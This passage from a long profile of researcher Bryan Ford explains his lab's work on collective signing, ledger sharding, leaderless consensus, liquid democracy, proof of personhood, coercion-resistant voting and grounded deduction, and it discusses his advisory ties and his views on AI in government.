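CoSi turned out to be insecure. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, which Ford co-authored and lists under May 2019 in his publications, found serious problems in all the known schemes that, like CoSi, combine signatures in two rounds of communication without using pairings, a more specialised kind of mathematics. Syta and colleagues had argued that the known properties of the underlying signatures made CoSi signatures impossible to forge, but their argument did not cover an attacker who runs many signing sessions at once.

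The attack works because responses from different rounds can be added together. A dishonest participant opens many rounds and collects an honest witness's *G*ᵛ in each before settling any value of *c*. The participant then adjusts its own contributions until the values of *c* add up to the one needed for a statement the witness has never seen. The witness responds correctly in every round, and the sum of its responses is a valid response for the forged statement.

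The lab could therefore no longer recommend CoSi in its original form, at least where witnesses take part in overlapping rounds. The flaw was in the mathematics of merging signatures and did not undermine the idea of having witnesses. The 2019 paper also presented a replacement, mBCJ, with a proof of security, and 16,384 signers could sign with it in about 2 seconds. Syta and colleagues had already described another option, BLS signatures, which do use pairings. They need only one trip and no random numbers, so the attack doesn't apply to them.

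### OmniLedger: splitting a ledger safely

Collective signing lets many servers approve something efficiently, but each of them still has to check it. In a typical cryptocurrency, every validator (a computer that checks payments) processes every payment, so adding validators doesn't let the system handle more payments. *OmniLedger*, a 2018 paper by Eleftherios Kokoris-Kogias, then Ford's doctoral student, with Jovanovic and colleagues, presented a ledger that processes payments faster as validators are added.

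OmniLedger divides the validators into groups, or "shards", and each group handles one part of the ledger. In tests, one group of 70 validators processed 439 payments a second, and 16 such groups processed 5,850.

Small groups are easier for an attacker to capture. A group's decisions are reliable only if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest. With 1,800 validators in a single group, an attacker would need 600 of them. If the validators are split into 25 groups of 72, 24 dishonest ones, or 1.3 percent of the total, are enough to capture one group, provided they can all join it.

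OmniLedger therefore assigns validators to groups at random and changes the assignments about once a day, moving a few validators at a time so that the groups can keep working. The validators jointly generate the random number used for the assignments, so none of them can choose it alone. A dishonest coordinator can discard an unfavorable result, but must then win another lottery to coordinate the next attempt. An attacker who controls a quarter of the validators would win ten lotteries in a row only about once in a million tries.

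Even a fair draw can put too many dishonest members in a group. If a quarter of all validators are dishonest, a group of 100 has 25 of them on average, and 34 are enough to capture it. The probability of drawing exactly *k* is C(100, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 100. The risk of capture is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from 34 to 100. For a group of 600, the same calculation starts at *k* = 200.

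| Group size | Average number dishonest | Enough to capture the group | Risk per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 34 | 2.76 percent |
| 600 | 150 | 200 | about 3 in a million |

With 16 groups of 100, an attacker has about a 36 percent chance of capturing at least one group in each draw. This was Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues' main objection to Elastico, an earlier system with groups of about that size. With seven groups of 600 and a new draw every day, an attacker would capture a group about once in 130 years.

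Larger groups confirm payments more slowly. In the tests, confirmation took about 8 seconds in groups of 70 and 14.5 seconds in groups of 600. According to the paper, groups of 70 are safe only if at most an eighth of all validators are dishonest.

*OmniLedger* reports 6,000 payments a second in its introduction and 13,000 in its results, both for 1,800 machines with an eighth of them dishonest. If speed grows in proportion to the number of groups, 25 groups should handle about 9,000, based on the 16-group test, so 13,000 looks high. The safer figure is 6,000, which Ford still used in 2025. It is above Visa's average of about 4,000, but Visa's peak rate is much higher, according to a 2018 review of the paper on Adrian Colyer's blog. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues estimated that reaching Visa's average with a quarter of the validators dishonest would take about 4,200 machines, more than they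 could test.

Splitting the ledger also complicates payments that draw on money in two groups. Each group first locks its share and issues a signed acceptance or refusal. If both accept, the payer shows the acceptances to the group that will hold the money, which then credits the payment. If one refuses, the payer uses the refusal to unlock the other share. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues expected most payments to involve more than one group, and acknowledged that if every payment involved every group, it would be better not to split the ledger.

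### QuePaxa: agreement without timeouts

Servers that keep copies of the same data must agree on the order of changes. In most consensus protocols, which produce this agreement, one server acts as leader and proposes each change, and the others replace it if they receive no message from it within a set time. This timeout is hard to choose. If it is ten seconds, a crashed leader halts the system for at least ten seconds. If it is a tenth of a second, a brief network delay can make the others replace a healthy leader, which also interrupts the system.

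Rival leaders can prevent each other from making progress. In Paxos, a classic protocol, server A reserves the next place in the sequence with a majority of the servers. If server B makes a newer reservation before A has finished, A's becomes invalid. A then tries again and invalidates B's, and this can go on forever. An attacker can also halt the system by flooding the current leader with traffic.

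Tennage, Băsescu and colleagues (2023), in *QuePaxa*, made it safe for several servers to propose at once. Pasindu Tennage and Cristina Băsescu were both doctoral students of Ford's. Suppose that there are five servers and that two of them propose different changes:

1. Each proposer sends its change to all five servers with random priority numbers. Each server keeps the first proposal it receives and reports it to both proposers. Each proposer waits for three replies, a majority, and adopts the proposal with the highest priority among them.
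2. Each proposer sends out the proposal it has adopted, and the servers record the highest priority they see.
3. The proposers ask what the servers recorded in step 2. If the best proposal in a majority of replies is the one that a proposer already holds, the decision is final.
4. Otherwise, the proposers exchange their best proposals once more and start a new round with those.

Any two majorities of five servers share at least one member, so once a majority has recorded a proposal, the other proposer will hear of it. If one proposer reaches a decision, the other carries the same change into any later round and can't decide on anything else. Each round succeeds at least half the time, so the chance of needing more than ten rounds is below one in a thousand. An attacker who can delay messages can't single out the winning proposal, because encryption hides the priorities.

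QuePaxa still uses a leader in normal conditions to save work. The leader may use the highest possible priority, and if its proposal reaches a majority first, the leader can decide after a single exchange. The other servers wait briefly before they propose. If they don't wait long enough, they mostly duplicate some work.

In tests on Amazon's cloud, QuePaxa processed 584,000 commands a second within one region and 250,000 across several, about as many as the standard version of Paxos. Under attacks that slowed or stopped the older protocols, its median delay across regions stayed below 380 milliseconds. QuePaxa kept its full speed when the other servers waited only a third of a message's round-trip time. Paxos and Raft, another common protocol, needed timeouts of at least 1.8 times the round-trip time to avoid stalls.

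However, QuePaxa assumes that the servers are honest. It can handle crashes and a hostile network, but a hacker who controls one server could send false messages that the protocol isn't designed to detect. QuePaxa therefore removes a single point of failure but doesn't provide full strongest-link security.

The internet company Cloudflare has since tried QuePaxa, after several incidents in which its systems lost their leaders. In July 2026, *Introducing Meerkat*, by Larisch, Halley and Leite, described an experimental service built on the protocol. In trials with up to 50 servers around the world, leaders failed constantly without any increase in errors. This is good independent evidence that the protocol is robust, but Cloudflare had not yet put the service into production. The service is also slow over long distances, because a server that isn't the leader usually needs three exchanges,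 so Cloudflare intends it for small amounts of data that rarely change.

### People, partners and outside interests

According to Ford's CV, nine doctoral students he advised or co-advised at EPFL finished between 2019 and 2025, after six at Yale. Several former members of the lab went on to academic posts. Ewa Syta, who led the work on collective signing as a Yale student, joined Trinity College in Connecticut. Philipp Jovanovic, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab from 2015 to 2019, moved to University College London. By 2023 Kokoris-Kogias was working at both the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Mysten Labs, a blockchain company. All three stayed involved in the lab's research and co-authored the QuePaxa paper.

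In 2017 Ford co-founded EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, which brings the institute's laboratories together with outside partners. One of its projects is MedCo, which lets hospitals share sensitive data with medical researchers without entrusting all of it to one organisation. The center describes MedCo as a system from Jean-Pierre Hubaux's lab, developed with Ford's lab and Lausanne University Hospital. The center also partners with the International Committee of the Red Cross on a project to reconnect families separated by war.

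Ford has advised the Red Cross on digital trust and data protection since 2016. His lab also worked with the organization on PriFi, which adapts Dissent's DC-nets to local networks and keeps delays short by leaving users' data on its normal route. *PriFi* (2017) reported that the system could carry voice and video calls but used a lot of local bandwidth, and that tests at Red Cross sites were under way.

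Ford has also advised companies with a commercial interest in his field. His CV lists roles at the blockchain firms DFINITY and ByzGen from 2017 to 2019, at Chainspace from 2018 to 2019 and at Taurus since 2018, and a seat on the advisory board of SEBA, a Swiss cryptocurrency bank, in 2020. ByzGen also funded a 115,000-franc research project of his. At least one of these roles overlapped with his published work. The OmniLedger paper, which appeared in 2018, described "great potential" in combining OmniLedger with a system called Chainspace, and Ford began advising the company of that name the same year. The CV gives no fees or shareholdings for the advisory roles, so the size of these interests is unclear.

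## Voting, proof of personhood and Ford's present work

Ford's May 2002 essay *Delegative Democracy* proposed a middle way between electing a parliament and having everyone vote on everything. Each voter can vote directly or hand their vote to anyone they trust, and that person can pass it on. People without the time or interest to follow politics still have a representative they picked themselves.

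The idea is now better known as liquid democracy. That name seems to have first appeared in a post by a user called "sayke" on a long-defunct wiki. Ford was one of many people to think of the idea. Lewis Carroll suggested in 1884 that candidates could pass on surplus votes, and the economists Gordon Tullock and James C. Miller proposed electronic versions in the 1960s.

A distinctive feature of Ford's version is that voters can choose different delegates for different topics. Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, gives the example of a city of 100,000 voters that divides its business into ten topics, each topic into ten subtopics, and each subtopic into ten again, making 1,000 forums. If every voter follows one forum, each forum has about 100 participants. A voter then needs at most nine delegates at each of the three levels, or 27 in all, to have a say in the other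 999. A country of a billion people with a million forums would need six levels and at most 54 choices per voter. The example assumes that interest is spread evenly across topics, which Ford acknowledges is unrealistic.

In the best-known trial, the German Pirate Party used liquid democracy for its internal debates, and one professor accumulated a large share of the votes, apparently by accident. Ford thinks the software may have been to blame, because it made voters give their whole vote to one person. His 2002 proposal let voters split their vote, and he later suggested rewarding those who do by counting the square root of each share. A voter who splits a vote equally between two delegates would give each √½, or 71 percent of a vote, and a voter who splits it among four would give each half a vote, or two votes in total. This would reduce the influence of celebrities, but a voter who trusts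 only one person would have half the influence of a voter who names four, which is an odd result in a system meant to make people equal.

Delegates also have to vote in public so that their supporters can check on them, which makes bribery possible. A vote buyer can tell the seller to register as a delegate and then watch how they vote. Ford's answer is to separate a delegate's public position from their own vote. The public position directs only the votes that others have given them, and they cast their own vote in secret, possibly against that position. Research on the subject continues, and his publication list, *Democracy*, includes an August 2025 work by David Holzwarth on how to count votes that people have split among delegates.

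### Sybil attacks and pseudonym parties

Any such system fails if one person can open a thousand accounts and vote with all of them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a psychiatric case of multiple personalities. Bans are also pointless if a banned person can open another account, which is why Dissent needed a closed group of known members.

In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that online abuse comes from accounts being disposable, not from their being anonymous. If each person can have only one account, a ban has consequences even when nobody knows who the person is. Ford and Strauss therefore thought that the many websites that respond to abuse by asking for real names were making a mistake.

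Their proposal was the pseudonym party. It uses the fact that a person has only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, describes how a party for a few hundred people could work:

1. Everyone gathers in a closed-off space, such as a lobby, before a fixed deadline. After it, people can leave but nobody can enter.
2. Each person shows a code, on a phone or on paper, as they leave. An organizer scans one code per person while a public screen shows the running total.
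3. The organizers publish the list of codes, which are random numbers without names. Anyone who watched or filmed the exit can check that the list is no longer than the number of people who came out.
4. Each code becomes a token that is valid until the next party, perhaps a month or a year later.

Attendees don't have to show identification and can wear masks. Parties in different cities must close their doors at the same moment so that nobody can attend two. The token is a proof of personhood, which shows that its holder is a real person with no other token.

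To protect privacy, the token holder's software gives each website a different tag, along with a cryptographic proof that the tag belongs to some token on the list. A site can tell if the same person signs up twice, but two sites can't compare tags to track someone. A social network could let people keep separate accounts for work and hobbies, and allow bots, while counting only one "like" per token.

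The term "proof of personhood" comes from a 2017 paper by Ford's lab, which applied the idea to cryptocurrencies. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve puzzles, and the winners add to the ledger and receive new coins. This wastes electricity and favours whoever has the cheapest power and the best hardware. The main alternative, proof of stake, gives people influence in proportion to the coins they own. *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed a currency called PoPCoin that would base participation on personhood instead, and suggested that it could support an experimental basic income. An income paid per person would give people a strong reason to cheat, so the tokens would have to be very hard to fake.

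### The case against the alternatives

In 2020 Ford compared pseudonym parties with other ways to verify that each account belongs to a different person. His four goals were that a method be open to everyone, give each person exactly one vote, resist attack, and protect privacy.

Identity documents, the obvious choice for proving personhood, are easy to forge. In *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology?*, Ford cites black-market prices of $15 for a passport scan, $1,000 for a forged passport good enough for online checks, and about $15,000 for a genuine one. A corrupt official can also issue real documents to invented people. Requiring documents also excludes refugees, stateless people and anyone else who has lost their papers.

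Biometrics are harder to lose. India's Aadhaar system has registered more than a billion people by their fingerprints and irises. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but preventing double registration requires comparing each new person with everyone already in the database. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, a new person's iris would match about 10,000 of a billion others. Aadhaar therefore combines ten fingerprints and two irises, which greatly reduces false matches. Even two irises would produce only 0.1 false matches on average if their errors were independent. But Ford points out that a fraudster with access to a registration machine could invent most of the prints and use one real finger, which would be enough to log in later but not enough to be flagged as a duplicate. His more basic objection is to the database itself, because people can't change their irises if someone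 steals the data.

Other systems ask people to vouch for their friends. Ford objects that friends can confirm what they have seen, such as that someone plays the piano, but not that the person has no second account. He also thinks they shouldn't be asked to, since people often have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate. Some researchers instead search the map of friendships for large clusters of fake accounts with few links to real people. This misses an attacker who gives each fake account its own real friends, or many users who each create two or three fake accounts.

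The closest rivals to pseudonym parties have people verify each other in small groups at fixed times. Idena does this online and Encointer in person. Both assign accounts to groups and must tolerate some absences. If an account has to appear only half the time, an attacker can maintain two accounts for each helper they hire. Sometimes a whole group consists of the attacker's own accounts, which can vouch for each other without anyone showing up. If accounts also earn money, the attacker can use the profit to add more accounts.

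Pseudonym parties are the only method Ford rates as able to meet all four goals. He acknowledges that the comparison is informal and somewhat unfair, since he judges other people's systems by goals they may not have had. It also compares working systems with known failures to a design that has not faced determined attackers on a large scale. His criticisms of the other methods seem stronger than his evidence that pseudonym parties would work.

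The most obvious objection is that many people can't attend. Some have to work, some are ill or in prison, and noon in one country is 3 a.m. in another. Ford suggests varying the times, or dividing the world into about three regions with separate deadlines, although people near a border could then collect two tokens. Workers could register in advance and agree to location tracking during the party to prove that they were elsewhere. Someone who misses a party would lose their own vote until the next one but keep any votes that other people had delegated to them. Ford has no solution for prisoners and people under constant surveillance, and he doubts that any system could give them a token they could use freely.

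Organizers could also invent attendees, or use AI-generated video to fake an entire event. Ford's defence is a secret lottery that sends volunteers from other cities to attend as ordinary participants and report afterwards. Corrupt organizers would have to bribe nearly every stranger who turned up. This seems a good deterrent in a large city, but in a village, where a stranger is easy to spot, organizers could behave honestly whenever one appeared.

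### AI impostors and AI in government

Proof of personhood has since entered the discussion of AI systems that pass for people online. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper by researchers from many organisations, examines credentials that would let someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The person proves their identity once to an issuer and can then use the credential with many services. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design these credentials for users, traces the concept back to proof of personhood.

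The 2024 group disagreed about whether issuers should rely on government documents, biometrics or people vouching for each other. Ford had rejected all three. The companies and governments that might issue such credentials already have documents and scanners, which are probably more practical for them than regular mass gatherings. Ford defends gatherings by arguing that people are harder to fool in person than on a video call. He expects this to remain true until there are convincing humanoid robots.

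Ford set out his position on AI in government in a 2020 conference address, *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*. In his view, a government may use AI to measure a car's speed or find the houses in an aerial photograph, but not to decide whether a driver looks suspicious or even to recommend which neighbourhoods need more police. His reasons are that people can't contest rules they can't read, that training AI on past decisions repeats their biases and makes the past a guide to what is right, and that an AI system is not accountable to the people it governs.

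He also rejected two common compromises. He argued that a human who has to approve each AI recommendation will usually just accept it, and that an AI system that produces rules people can understand will still have picked the ones that best fit past mistakes. He wanted AI influence on policy to be illegal. Such a ban may be hard to apply in practice, because deciding what a sensor detects and how many errors are acceptable is partly a matter of policy.

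Ford was more permissive about individual voters. In *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, he noted that many Europeans already use websites that recommend a party, and that stopping them would require invading their privacy. He suggested allowing such tools inside electronic voting systems if the tools' code is public and the authorities publish how many people use them.

### Votes that nobody can buy

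A voter in a polling booth can take a bribe and then vote as they like, because the buyer can't see the ballot. At home, the buyer or an abusive relative can watch them vote. A voting system has coercion resistance if voters can't prove how they voted, so that threats and bribes can't be enforced. Postal voting lacks it, and Ford wrote in 2020 that almost all electronic voting also lacks it.

Switzerland, where people vote about four times a year and mostly by post, has tried online voting for years. In 2021 and 2022 Ford was one of the outside experts who examined Swiss Post's system for the federal government. His report, *Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System*, published in April 2022, covered the system's architecture. Voters receive a sheet of secret codes by post. After they vote, the servers send back the codes for the choices they received. If a voter's computer has changed the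 vote, these won't match the codes printed beside the voter's intended choices. Four separate groups of servers compute the codes, and only one has to be honest, much as in Ford's anytrust designs. Voters still have to trust the equipment that generates and prints the sheets, and the codes don't stop anyone from watching a voter at home. The government concluded from the examination as a whole that the system had improved substantially but needed more work, and three cantons resumed trials in 2023.

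Ford's lab developed a different approach, a voting system called Votegral. Ford's doctoral student Louis-Henri Merino led the work on Votegral and its registration system, TRIP. The group presented TRIP in October 2025 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference. Voters register once in person and can then vote online in several elections. At registration, a machine in a private booth prints one real credential and as many fake ones as the voter wants. A voter under pressure can give a fake credential to the person applying the pressure, or vote with it while that person watches. The system accepts a vote cast with a fake credential but silently leaves it out of the count.

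The voter has to know which credential is real without being able to prove it. TRIP achieves this through the order in which the machine prints:

- For a real credential, the machine prints the first part of a cryptographic proof. The voter then picks an envelope with a random number on it and scans it, and the machine prints the rest.
- For a fake credential, the voter scans the envelope first, and the machine then prints everything at once.

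The order matters for the same reason as in CoSi, where each signer had to commit to a value before learning the number *c*. For a single signer with public key *X*, a response *r* is valid if the committed value *V* equals *G*ʳ*X*ᶜ. Someone who doesn't know the secret key can't find the right *r* once *V* is fixed. But if they know in advance that *c* is 6, they can pick any *r*, say 5, and calculate *V* = *G*⁵*X*⁶. These values pass the same check, although they prove nothing. TRIP uses a somewhat more complex version to prove that a credential is the one that will count. A real proof and a fake one look the same on paper, and only the voter saw which part came first.

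This also protects voters from a rigged machine. To keep the real credential and give the voter a fake, the machine has to prompt for the envelope too early. Voters who notice the order therefore don't have to trust the machine, unless they are under pressure. In that case they do, because the machine could reveal which credential is real to the person threatening them.

The group tested the idea on 150 people in Boston, who registered and voted in a mock election. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) reports that 120 of them learned about fake credentials, while the other 30 used a version without fakes. Of the 120, 96 percent understood what the fakes were for, and 53 percent said they would create some in a real election. Twenty-two percent had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew directly of a case, so the problem does not seem purely theoretical. Of all 150 participants, 83 percent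 created and used their credentials correctly.

Ten percent of the 120 mistakenly voted with a fake credential. In a real election their votes would not have counted, and the system could not have warned them, because a warning would also reveal to a vote buyer that the credential was fake. This is probably the most serious obstacle to using the system, since an error rate of even one percent could decide a close election.

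Some participants also encountered a dishonest machine. Just under half of those who had been taught what to look for noticed and reported it, compared with about one in ten of the others. Even the lower rate would expose large-scale fraud. If each voter has a 10 percent chance of noticing, a machine that cheats 50 voters will go undetected only about 0.5 percent of the time. But a machine that cheats ten voters will go undetected about 35 percent of the time, which could matter in a local election. A voter who complains also can't prove the order of printing, so officials would need some way to test the machine.

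Before governments could use Votegral in public elections, its designers would have to greatly reduce mistakes with fake credentials and test the system on more people in more places. Election offices would also need booths that nobody can film in. In 2020, Ford suggested that a victim whose abuser waits outside and searches them afterwards could assign their vote to a trusted delegate while still in the booth, then throw the real credential away.

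### Present role and grounded deduction

In August 2026, Ford's home page still listed him as head of the DEDIS lab at EPFL, with an open invitation to prospective doctoral students. He has also taught EPFL's course on decentralized systems engineering. His most recent work on democracy, from July 2026, is about voting in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared money through software. Most DAOs give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own, the "one dollar, one vote" arrangement that proof of personhood is meant to replace.

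Ford has also moved into logic. In 2024 he introduced "grounded deduction", a system of reasoning that allows a definition to refer to itself. The classic difficulty is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If *L* stands for this sentence, then *L* is defined as "not *L*". In ordinary logic, if *L* is true, then it is also false. That is a contradiction, so *L* must be false. But then "not *L*" is true, and that is the definition of *L*, so *L* is also true. A logic that contains one contradiction can prove anything, including that 1 equals 2, so logicians normally forbid such definitions.

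Grounded deduction allows the definition but blocks the argument. Before anyone can assume *L* to derive a contradiction, they must prove that *L* is either true or false. That requires proving that "not *L*" is either true or false, which in turn depends on *L*. Because the proof can never begin, *L* remains a permitted sentence without a truth value, and no contradiction follows. The approach draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences also have no truth value.

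The same problem occurs in software. Programmers routinely write functions that call themselves, and some of these never finish. Many tools for proving that programs are correct accept such a function only after the user has shown that it always finishes. In Ford's system, the user can define the function first and prove that it finishes only when they want to reason about its result. This takes extra work, because the user has to prove that statements have truth values, which ordinary logic assumes.

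In 2025 Ford and two co-authors applied the approach to arithmetic. They used Isabelle, a computer proof assistant, to check that the basic part of the system is free of contradictions. That part lacks the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", which most of mathematics requires, so they add these on top of it as ordinary computations. They describe the system as a first step towards a logic for everyday use.
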